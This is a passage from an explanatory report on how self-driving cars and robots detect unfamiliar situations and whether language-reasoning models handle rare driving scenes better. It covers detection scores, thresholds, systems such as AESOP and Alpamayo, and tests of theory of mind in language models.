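D² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ).

Here e is the new embedding, μ is the category's average embedding, and the matrix Σ describes how the training examples vary around that average. If the numbers in the embedding vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by its typical size before combining them. Say an embedding has two numbers, with averages of 10 and 20 and typical deviations of 1 and 5. The input (13, 20) has a Mahalanobis distance of 3. The input (10, 26) is twice as far from the average in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.2, because the second number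 often varies that much.

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that engineers train separately on the same data. The networks should agree on familiar inputs, but nothing in their training makes them agree on unfamiliar ones. The usual score is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty in Sadigh's probing planner. If one network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53. If both networks give 50%, the disagreement is zero, and the picture may just be a blurry example of something familiar.

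A *generative model* learns how probable inputs are. Its novelty score for an input x is −log p(x), which is high when x is improbable. A *world model* predicts what a robot's sensors will record next, based on recent readings and the robot's actions. Its novelty score is the difference between that prediction and what the sensors then record.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used a world model's prediction error and its estimate of its own uncertainty to detect robot failures. They trained the model on successful runs of a two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre while a technician steered it remotely. They then tested it on 7 normal runs and 9 failures, mostly dropped cables. Averaged over repeated tests, the uncertainty score detected 95% of the failures and the prediction error detected 88%. In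 one run, the uncertainty rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable. It also rose during harmless, abandoned attempts to grab a cable, because the training runs contained few such attempts.

### From a score to an alarm

Engineers usually set the threshold using ordinary data because they have few examples of anomalies. If they score 1,000 ordinary driving scenes and choose a threshold that 950 of them fall below, the detector will raise a false alarm in about 5% of ordinary scenes. The table shows the expected results over a million scenes if the detector also catches 95% of anomalous scenes and one scene in 100,000 is anomalous.

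| Type of scene | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,990 | about 50,000 |
| Anomalous | 10 | 9 or 10 |

Only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. A car that scores one scene a second would have three false alarms a minute. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, and a detector that strict would probably miss many anomalies. Waiting for several alarms in a row has limited benefit because consecutive scenes are so similar. An odd shadow that sets off the detector will probably do so again a second later.

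How well a system detects anomalies can depend heavily on the threshold. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained one world model on successful readings and another on known types of failure, and the system labels a video an anomaly if neither model predicts it well. When they set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores from a separate set of videos, the system correctly classified about 91% of the successes, known failures and anomalies alike. It detected only 77% of the anomalies when they used the 95th percentile, and none when they used the highest score.

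Both groups base their thresholds on *conformal prediction*, which can guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate. Suppose engineers have scored seven normal runs, and an eighth takes place under the same conditions. Each of the eight is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a one in eight chance of exceeding the rest. Ward and colleagues had seven runs to set their threshold, so they couldn't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 12.5%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would require about a million normal runs.

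The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the system misses. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold if the surroundings, the operator's behaviour or the condition of the hardware changes. A distribution shift can therefore invalidate the threshold that the detector uses to find such shifts.

Detectors for road scenes often give each pixel its own anomaly score. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 models on RoadAnomaly, 60 pictures of unexpected objects on roads. When set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the best model also flagged 2% of the ordinary ones, and the worst flagged 70%. Even 2% is about 40,000 pixels in a two-megapixel picture. RbA, one of the better models, flagged 5% of the ordinary pixels on this test but 82% on another, ADE-OoD. A good result on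 one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a different road.

### Why detectors miss unfamiliar things

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better thresholds alone would not fix these problems. A classifier's confidence measures how clearly an input belongs to one known category rather than another, and distance measures how unusual the input's embedding is. Neither measures the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

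In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them very similar embeddings. When a random dog picture was paired with a random picture from the known categories, the dog had the higher Mahalanobis score only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

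*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a similar experiment. A network was trained on six categories of picture and then given pictures from four others. Training had moved the known categories away from the centre of the embedding space. Most of the new pictures stayed near the centre, but others landed among the known ones, where no distance score could distinguish them. Dietterich suggests training on far more varied data, so that a network has suitable features for representing something new, such as a person riding a one-wheeled electric board.

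Larger models trained on more data help, but Li and colleagues found that progress was slow on difficult tests. They trained a classifier on embeddings of both unfamiliar and ordinary pictures, but even with the largest model they examined, it couldn't tell some of the unfamiliar pictures from ordinary ones.

A model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether a picture resembles its training data. Confidence can be low for an ordinary photograph of several objects because more than one label is correct, and high for a picture unlike the training data, such as the aeroplane that looked like a cat. Across 14 image models, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary pictures also accepted, on average, over 60% of pictures unlike the training data.

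Ensembles can also become worse at detecting unfamiliar situations as they train on more ordinary data, because their networks have less room to disagree. In theory, the networks all converge on the same answers. Li and colleagues showed that a related method, which estimates how uncertain a network's weights are, got worse at detecting foreign pictures as the amount of ordinary training data grew. A company that keeps recording ordinary traffic could therefore make its cars better at driving but this kind of detector less useful.

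Generative models can even rate unfamiliar data as more probable than the data they trained on. For example, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. One reason is that the most probable input may be nothing like a typical one. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable input is 1,000 zeros, with a probability density about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical input, but inputs drawn this way practically never look like that. Similarly, a blank grey image could get a higher likelihood than any real photograph.

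A perfect generative model would still not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is foreign depends on the ratio

p(input | foreign) / p(input | ordinary),

and a generative model of ordinary data supplies only the bottom half. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs −3 and 3 are equally improbable as ordinary data, so a likelihood score treats them alike. But 3 is about 55 times as probable under the foreign curve as under the ordinary one, while −3 is about 3,000 times less probable. Only the input of 3 is a good reason for an alarm.

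Engineers can add examples of unfamiliar data to the training set, but they have to guess what kind the system will encounter. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "other", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a network to be uncertain about a large collection of unfamiliar pictures. This improved its detection of unfamiliar pictures on most tests, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by over 10%.

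### What the theorems rule out

In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn out-of-distribution detection under certain general conditions. Learning here means that, given enough training data, a method gets close to the best possible detector whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) develops the theory further.

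A simple example shows why detecting foreign inputs is hard. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and half of the inputs in use are foreign. The best detector flags everything above 1 if the foreign inputs all fall between 1 and 2, but everything below 1 if they all fall between 0 and 1. The training data are identical in both cases, so no method can learn from them which detector to use.

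Fang points out that some of the conditions the theorems require may not hold in practice. The problem in this example disappears, for instance, if foreign inputs never overlap with ordinary ones. Fang also gives conditions under which detection is learnable and offers theoretical support for some existing methods.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice and that the theory has been too pessimistic. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, which roughly means that one fixed amount of data is enough for every case the theory allows, from *non-uniform* learnability, where harder cases may need more. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. Detection is therefore possible in principle in more settings, but an engineer who doesn't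 know how hard a case is still can't tell how much data is enough.

The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing has a similar limit. A detector can calculate the ratio in Bayes' rule only if engineers assume something about what foreign inputs look like, and they often have no good basis for doing so. Measuring how unusual an input is may be the best they can do.

A car also doesn't strictly need to detect whether an input is unlike its training data, as long as it can detect when it is likely to make a mistake. Low confidence can be a useful warning of a mistake even when the input is ordinary. Li and colleagues partly agree, since they want engineers to decide which changes a system should flag and which it should handle. If a car can still read a stop sign with snow on it, it should handle the snow without flagging it.

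### Familiar objects with an unusual meaning

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, a review of the field by Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), gives three examples of inputs a driving system might need to flag: a kangaroo, a vehicle with an unusually large bull bar, and a familiar object in different light. The angry driver is unlike all of these. A classifier can label the object behind as a car with near certainty, and the car's embedding can be close to thousands of others. An ensemble's estimates of the car's position and speed can match, and a generative model of single pictures need not assign a low probability to a car four metres away.

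A detector could instead score the whole combination of tailgating, weaving and honking. In the invented figures used earlier for the angry driver, about one driver in 1,100 does all three. But a detector that flags rare combinations would also flag many harmless ones. If a scene has 30 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, every possible scene has a probability of about one in a billion. Nearly every moment of driving is unique if described in enough detail, so rarity alone can't distinguish an angry driver from something harmless, such as a blue van beside a bakery.

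A world model has a better chance, because it uses changes over time. Its prediction error might jump when the angry driver behind suddenly changes lane. But the error doesn't show why a movement was unexpected, so it might also jump when a considerate driver swerves round a pothole. And if the angry driver keeps weaving, the model may learn to predict the weaving from the recent history, and the error will fall.

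### Detecting odd scenes with a language model

Elhafsi and colleagues, who studied the traffic lights on a truck, tried to directly detect when a scene's meaning is unusual. Their system turns a camera image into a written list of what is in view, and a language model checks whether anything on the list could make the car behave dangerously. Books and web pages contain enough about trucks and traffic lights for the model to infer that lights being transported don't control traffic. But reasoning in words takes time, and a car would have to run the model constantly.

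AESOP, a system by Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, splits the job in two. Before the robot goes into service, a small language model computes an embedding for a description of each ordinary scene it has recorded. While the robot is running, the system computes an embedding e for the current scene and compares it with every stored embedding e′ using *cosine similarity*:

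similarity = (e · e′) / (|e| |e′|).

A fast detector can compare an embedding of the current scene, a list of numbers that represents it, with the embeddings of stored scenes. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and lower the more their directions differ. The simplest version raises an alarm if even the most similar stored scene isn't similar enough. A larger language model runs only after an alarm, to reason about whether the anomaly matters and choose a response. On a computer small enough for a drone, the fast detector took about a twentieth of a second, including the time to list the objects in the scene. GPT-4, accessed over the internet, took 19 seconds to reason through a scene.

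Sinha and colleagues compared detectors on the simulated drives from Elhafsi and colleagues' study.

| Detector | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, from the car's object detector | 40% | 13% |
| Elhafsi and colleagues' method | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning about the image | 89% | 10% |
| AESOP, small text model (MPNet) | 69% | 5% |
| AESOP, larger text model (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
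| AESOP, image model (CLIP) | 86% | 5% |
| The same image model on new routes | 99% | 57% |

The two text versions of AESOP had an advantage because the researchers gave them perfectly accurate lists of objects. The real object detector sometimes described an ordinary simulated stop sign as an "image of a stop sign", which would be a serious anomaly if true. The last row matters more for actual driving. When the stored scenes came only from other routes, the image model treated slight differences in the view as anomalies and raised false alarms in more than half of the ordinary scenes.

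The best result was 95% of anomalies caught with a 5% false alarm rate. The hypothetical detector from earlier had the same rates, and only one in 5,300 of its alarms was real. The slow reasoner is supposed to remove most of the false ones. In a separate test on written scenarios for a flying taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If the slow reasoner had these rates in the earlier example, about 5,000 false alarms would remain for every eight or nine real ones. Newer models should do better than GPT-4, but they would have to dismiss nearly all of the false alarms.

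AESOP might also miss the angry driver, because its fast detector compares descriptions of what is present at one moment. "A car behind, a car to the left" would match thousands of stored scenes. Engineers would have to add to the description that the car behind has followed closely for ten seconds, changed lanes four times and held down its horn. A language model would very likely recognise anger in that description, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

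### The robotic crane

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested methods for detecting anomalies in how something moves. They recorded 240 runs of a robotic crane under human control. In 80 runs nothing went wrong, in 120 a motor was weaker than normal or not working, and in 40 something struck the load or its cable. Their system, AWARE, combines a world model's prediction errors with an estimate of hidden properties such as motor strength. They scored each method by *average precision*, which summarises how many alarms are real across different thresholds. Random scores get 0.17 and a perfect method gets 1.

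| Method | Accurate motion tracking | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP's fast detector | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Best other world model | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| AWARE | 0.93 | 0.77 |

To run AESOP on the crane, the researchers converted its measurements into phrases such as "slewing left slowly", with only five words for speed. A motor running at 75% of its normal speed may still count as "slow", so the description stays the same. They also used a small language model and left out the slow reasoner. The test shows how much physical detail a short description can lose, but it doesn't show that AESOP is bad at detecting strange meanings, because the crane's faults weren't semantic anomalies. To recognise an angry driver, a car needs both the physical detail and the meaning, because it has to detect the swerving and interpret it as anger.

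A vision-language model that scored short sequences of video frames missed 21 of the 40 collisions, even though its prompt described what to look for. AWARE learns what is normal under fixed operating conditions, so Beddow and colleagues warn that a mobile robot could raise false alarms just by moving onto different ground.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car still has time to respond. In AESOP's hardware test, GPT-3.5 took three seconds to reason about a scene, and GPT-4 took 19. At 65 mph, a car travels about 90 metres in three seconds and about 550 metres in 19. Faster models shorten these distances, but a car that relies on a distant computer can still face network delays.

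AESOP allows for the slow reasoner's delay by planning several escape routes in advance. A drone heading for a landing pad might also have plans to land in a field or a car park. After an alarm, the escape plans all start with the same movements, which last as long as the slow reasoner could need, so every option is still open when the answer arrives. The drone usually slows down while it waits. In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that kept escape routes but ignored the delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that started planning only after the danger was confirmed succeeded 15% of the time.

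Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen area if the language model's answer arrives within the time limit, at least one escape plan exists at the start, and the drone moves as its model predicts. The proof doesn't show that the language model chose well or that the area is still safe. An empty field will usually still be empty four seconds later, but a gap in the next lane of a freeway may have closed.

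Stopping is the most obvious fallback for a car, but it can be dangerous. A driver approaching at 65 mph needs roughly 100 metres to react and brake, so a car that stops just past a bend or in a fast lane could cause a crash. Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

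Handing control to a person inside the car works only if someone is there and paying attention. The operator in the Uber crash was apparently watching television, and a robotaxi may have no one on board who can drive. Remote workers can help with some decisions, but they may misjudge a scene, as in Austin, or be too busy to answer. When a power cut turned off many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the dark lights as four-way stops, but some requested confirmation from remote staff. According to Waymo, so many requests arrived at once that the delays added to the congestion. Such requests tend to cluster because one change in conditions can affect a whole fleet.

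A robot has better options when it has time to look again or ask for help. When Ho and colleagues' inspection robot gets a blurry view of a gauge, it zooms in and tries again, and when it recognises a known failure, it makes a note to come back later. Each check took about three minutes, mostly because of network delays, but this was acceptable because the gauge stays in place. *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that has trained on pens and markers and then encounters a pencil. A person tells it which known object the pencil corresponds to, and it asks for more detail as long as the matching training examples involve different movements. It can then reuse what it learned about pens.

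The right response also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If one alarm in 5,300 is real and each response delays the car by two seconds, the car loses about three hours for every real anomaly. That delay is reasonable if it prevents a serious crash. But if the car stopped in fast traffic at every alarm, the unnecessary stops could easily cause more harm than the one useful stop prevents. A car can therefore use a sensitive detector if it usually responds by leaving a little more room, but it needs a much more reliable one if it responds by stopping.

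A single unfamiliarity score isn't enough for a self-driving car to choose whether to brake, keep going or move over. It also needs at least rough information about what is wrong. If the problem is an angry driver behind, for example, even slowing down could be a mistake.

### What detection can prove about safety

Companies that build safety-critical systems often prepare a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument covers only the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions its makers designed it for. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that OOD detection can support the argument by showing when the system has left those conditions. It can also record design assumptions that turned out to be wrong, so engineers know what to fix.

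A situation can be inside a system's design domain but outside its training distribution. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a car designed to read traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its design domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may have too few examples in the training data. The car may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data did cover. Angry drivers are inside the design domain of any car that uses public roads, so a monitor that checks only whether the car is outside its domain would never flag one.

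A safety case can reasonably include a specific claim, such as that a car detects heavy fog within two seconds in 99% of tests. It can't support the claim that the car will detect every unfamiliar situation, because, as Dietterich points out, no method can guarantee that. Dietterich therefore recommends counting anomalies and near misses after a system goes into service, since both can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone gets hurt.

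However, near misses can be hard to find in a car's own records. Dietterich gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a driverless car that is supposed to stay at least two metres from people. The car's records show that it kept the required distance, so nothing seems to have gone wrong. To find the near miss, a program has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't moved. It would need to do the same for a motorist who brakes hard to avoid a driverless car and then honks.

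## Do models that reason in language handle rare situations better?

A detector can warn that a scene is strange, but a self-driving car must also identify roughly what is wrong to choose a good response. A language model may be able to do this. People have written a great deal about road rage, and about police officers who wave traffic through red lights, so a model trained on much of that writing has probably learned what both usually mean. If so, developers can connect what the model learned from text to the car's steering and brakes instead of recording thousands of angry drivers, though making that connection is proving difficult.

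### How words become a path

A *vision-language-action model* takes in images and text and produces movements as well as reasoning in words. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build one from a *backbone* and an *action head*. The backbone, usually a model already trained on huge amounts of text and pictures, combines the camera images with the car's speed and a written instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". The action head turns the result into a movement. Some heads write the movement as text, some calculate it directly, some pick from a list of candidate paths, and some start with random numbers and refine them into a path.

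Because reasoning in words is slow, some developers use a *dual-system* design, in which a large model reasons and a faster planner drives. Others use one model for both.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a single model that writes a sentence or two of reasoning before planning each path. For example, it wrote "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers" ("ego" is the car itself). A decoder then plans about six seconds of driving in steps of a tenth of a second. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, then adjusts them over a few rounds to fit the images and the written reasoning. Using acceleration and curvature instead of a list of positions helps produce paths a real car can follow.

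### Training a car to give reasons

NVIDIA first trained the model to copy recorded paths, then to copy written reasons. The reasons in earlier collections were often vague, such as "be cautious", which doesn't specify an action. Some cited causes that hadn't happened yet, because the person or model writing them could see the whole video.

To prevent this, NVIDIA's human labellers first watch only the two seconds before a decision and list what might have caused it. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the decision from a fixed list (such as yielding or changing lanes), and write a short explanation linking the causes to the decision. NVIDIA used models such as GPT-5 to label most of the 700,000 clips in a similar way.

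The last stage uses *reinforcement learning*. The model produces several answers for the same scene, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Another large model rates the reasoning from 0 to 5. A simple rule awards a point if the path's steering and speed both match the written reasoning. A further score penalises collisions, jerky movements and distance from the human driver's path. The table shows the results as NVIDIA added these rewards.

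| Rewards used | Reasoning (0 to 5) | Text matches path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the model's explanations got much better, but its driving matched them less often. The improvement in reasoning may also be overstated, because the final test used the same kind of grader that had supplied the rewards.

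### What the gains show

An *open-loop* test compares the model's planned path with a recording of a human driver, and the plan doesn't affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, the model controls the car, on a road or in a simulator, so a small mistake can grow into a large one.

NVIDIA's headline gain of 12% comes from an open-loop test, in which the model predicts paths for recorded scenes but does not drive. On difficult scenes, its path error was 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for the same model trained only on paths. On more ordinary scenes, the gain was about 5%. Both figures count only the best of six predicted paths, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

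The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenes in a simulator. The car left the road in 11% of them, down from 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA reports this as a 25% reduction, but it is a drop from about three scenes to two, and the margins of error overlap. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km, but it hardly changed when NVIDIA excluded close encounters from behind (0.86 against 0.87 km).

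The other cars in this simulator follow their recorded paths whatever the test car does, so they can't brake when it slows down. The simulator also can't show whether the test car would anger other drivers.

NVIDIA also used the model to drive a car through city streets without a person taking over. It reports no comparison with a model that doesn't reason, so the drive shows that the system works in a real car but not that the reasoning helped. The whole process took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write about 40 word fragments. A car at 65 mph travels about two metres in those 70 milliseconds, which is a small delay to accept if the reasoning is useful.

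### Separating the reasoning from the driving

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The high-level model describes the scene and nearby traffic, then writes an instruction such as "accelerate cautiously with a slight left adjustment to avoid the construction site". The low-level model plans the path from the instruction, the camera image and the car's recent motion, but doesn't receive the description.

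In 220 closed-loop scenarios in the CARLA simulator, SteerVLA got a driving score of 90.71 out of 100, 4.77 points higher than SimLingo, the best earlier system in the comparison. Dividing the work between two models accounted for 2.87 of those points. The more detailed instructions and the written descriptions added the other 1.90, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

On 11 long-tail scenarios, including roadworks, accidents and blocked intersections, the lead was 8.04 points, as expected if reasoning helps most in rare situations. But the researchers chose the 11 scenarios themselves and trained SteerVLA on data from the same simulator, so the scenes may have been somewhat familiar to it. SteerVLA did worse than SimLingo at merging, which often depends on working out whether another driver will make room.

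Each decision took 2.51 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph would travel about 73 metres. The delay didn't matter in the tests, which ran entirely in simulation, and Gao and colleagues didn't try to make the system fast. In an open-loop test on real recordings, a version with larger models did about as well as existing methods.

### Reasons as teaching material

A model might benefit from learning about reasons even if it doesn't write any while driving. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20,000 clips from the driverless-car company Motional. The clips show unusual situations, including aggressive cut-ins, hard braking and people who step out suddenly. They total 105 hours and came from 10,000 hours of driving, according to *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, by Motional's Kannan (2026).

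The labels cover where things are, what the car did and why, and what would probably have happened if it had done something else. The labels for these hypothetical outcomes are judgments by models and human reviewers.

Huang and colleagues trained versions of one model that differed only in these labels. The version that learned only from paths scored 64.98 out of 100 on planning, and the version with all three kinds of label scored 73.09. Neither wrote any reasoning during the test. In a separate comparison, a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan, while a similar version without written reasoning scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds.

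This result makes NVIDIA's gains harder to interpret. NVIDIA compared a model trained on reasons with one trained only on paths, so the 12% gain could come from what the model learned in training rather than from the sentences it writes while driving. All the nuReasoning planning tests are open-loop, and half of the score before safety penalties depends on how closely the model's path resembles the human driver's.

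The dataset also tests whether general knowledge is enough. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no extra training on driving, got 55% of the multiple-choice questions about driving decisions right and 38% of those about alternative actions. After training on nuReasoning, a much smaller open model got 74% and 83%. Some of this gap probably comes from learning the labels' conventions, such as where "suboptimal" ends and "unsafe" begins. Even so, a model with general knowledge about driving seems to need training on driving examples before it can apply that knowledge.

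### When the text and the path disagree

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* compares the reasoning that models write with the paths they then produce. It uses KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of a thousand scenes in which night driving and overtaking count as rare. In one scene, a model writes that the car should slow down and steer slightly left because part of the lane is closed, but the path it produces goes straight on at the same speed.

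To measure this, Wagner and colleagues use simple rules to turn each planned path into a list of actions, such as slowing down or steering left. A small language model converts the matching parts of the text into embeddings, and a program labels each part with the action whose reference embedding is most similar. In tests with reworded actions in English, Spanish and Chinese, this method was right about 95% of the time, so misreading the text can't explain most of the disagreement.

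The researchers also scored every path out of 10. A path close to an expert's earns 8 to 10 points, depending on comfort. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed earns 5 to 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction earns 2 to 4. Leaving the road earns 1 and crashing earns 0. They then gave the actions in the text to a simple program that calculates how a car would move, and scored the resulting path too.

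| Model | Text and path fully agree | Score of the model's own path | Score when following the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
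| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Full agreement is a strict standard because all four actions have to match. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions, so if matches were independent, all four would match in about 10% of scenes, close to the 14% in the table. The 14% is still a poor result for a family of models whose first member was trained specifically for consistency. NVIDIA's own figure of 85% came from a simpler rule and scenes much like the training data.

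Following the text improved the plan for eight of the ten models. These models often wrote down a better action than they carried out, so their main weakness seems to be turning a decision into a path. This resembles the Waymo that detected a flood and drove into it, although that car's software may work quite differently. Developers could fix this weakness by giving the written action to a separate controller, much as SteerVLA does.

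The two Alpamayo models are the exceptions, and they are also the best planners in the table. Their own paths were better than the ones their written reasoning described. Alpamayo 2 usually didn't follow its written reasoning, and its own path beat every other result in the study.

The researchers next blocked the reasoning from influencing the path. Three of the four models improved very slightly, and OneVL got very slightly worse. When the researchers made the Alpamayo models write nonsense, the paths remained mostly sensible. The models were probably planning from the camera images and making little use of their written reasoning.

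Reasoning models tended to do better on these scenes than older end-to-end models, which scored between 2.74 and 3.52. But the two groups also differ in size and training data. NVIDIA, for instance, drew on 80,000 hours of driving for Alpamayo-R1. Since results changed little without the reasoning, the data may explain more of the lead than the reasoning does. The tests are also open-loop, although their scores correlate moderately (0.59) with closed-loop results in a simulator.

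Wagner and colleagues argue that written reasoning is more useful for checking a model than people tend to assume, because it usually describes a better action than the one the model took. That is a good reason to use the text for planning, but it gives little reason to trust the text as an explanation. After a crash, investigators want to know what caused the car to act as it did, and they can't learn that from text that barely affects the car's path. OneVL's text has no effect on the path, because a separate part of the model produces the text.

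### Do language models have theory of mind?

The hypothesis assumes that language models can work out what people believe, want and feel. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and often test it in children with a *false-belief task*. In one such task, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. To predict what that person thinks is inside, the child has to set aside their own knowledge of the contents and consider what the person has seen.

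*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty new tasks of this kind, written so that it couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children. But Tomer Ullman, who worked on the experiments with infants and effort, had already found that small changes to the tasks could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. When the bag was transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model still often predicted that they would believe the label, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end.

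Leading models now often pass the short classic tests. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used three harder tests, with long sequences of household actions or conversations that people join and leave. They tested models with step-by-step reasoning, then with a program that tracks events. The model translates the story into simple actions such as "open", "grab" and "tell". The program checks whether each action is possible and updates a record of where everything is and who has seen or heard what. The model then answers from that record.

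| Test | People | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the record | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household actions | 82.5% | 69.4% | 90.9% | 54.2% | 74.5% |
| Actions and conversation | 93.5% | 58.6% | 88.6% | 58.9% | 78.0% |
| Group conversation | 87.5% | 40.5% | 79.3% | 46.4% | 80.0% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that the models fail mostly because they lose track of events, and less because they reason poorly about beliefs. The results only partly support this, because the record of events includes who has seen what, which is most of what a model needs to answer a false-belief question.

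They also examined 40 of the mistakes GPT-4o made with the record, and in 27 it failed to reason about beliefs, goals or alternatives. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for chips. In the food-truck experiment, by contrast, people infer that a student who walks past a truck wants something else.

A model can recognise a person's mental state and still fail to predict what that person will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* that a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, identified people's mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so the model did worse than guessing, which would have been right about half the time, because it consistently made the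 same kind of mistake.

A reminder of the person's mental state raised the model's score on behaviour to 63.2%, so the model had much of the ability but didn't use it without help. The driving models that write down a good action and then plan a different one have a similar problem. Saxena and colleagues tested only three fairly small models, so the gap may be smaller in larger ones.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internal workings of two open models to see how they solve false-belief tasks. Some components in the middle layers track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. They do this for beliefs and for out-of-date photographs, which involve no mind. Components in later layers retrieve the answer.

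Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs. For driving, a general mechanism could be enough. If a motorist wrongly believes the next lane is empty, a self-driving car needs only to represent the difference between that belief and the actual road, and predict what the motorist will do. It is less clear whether the same mechanism helps with anger, because anger depends on what someone wanted and whom they blame, and these tests mainly cover beliefs and goals.

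### Gestures

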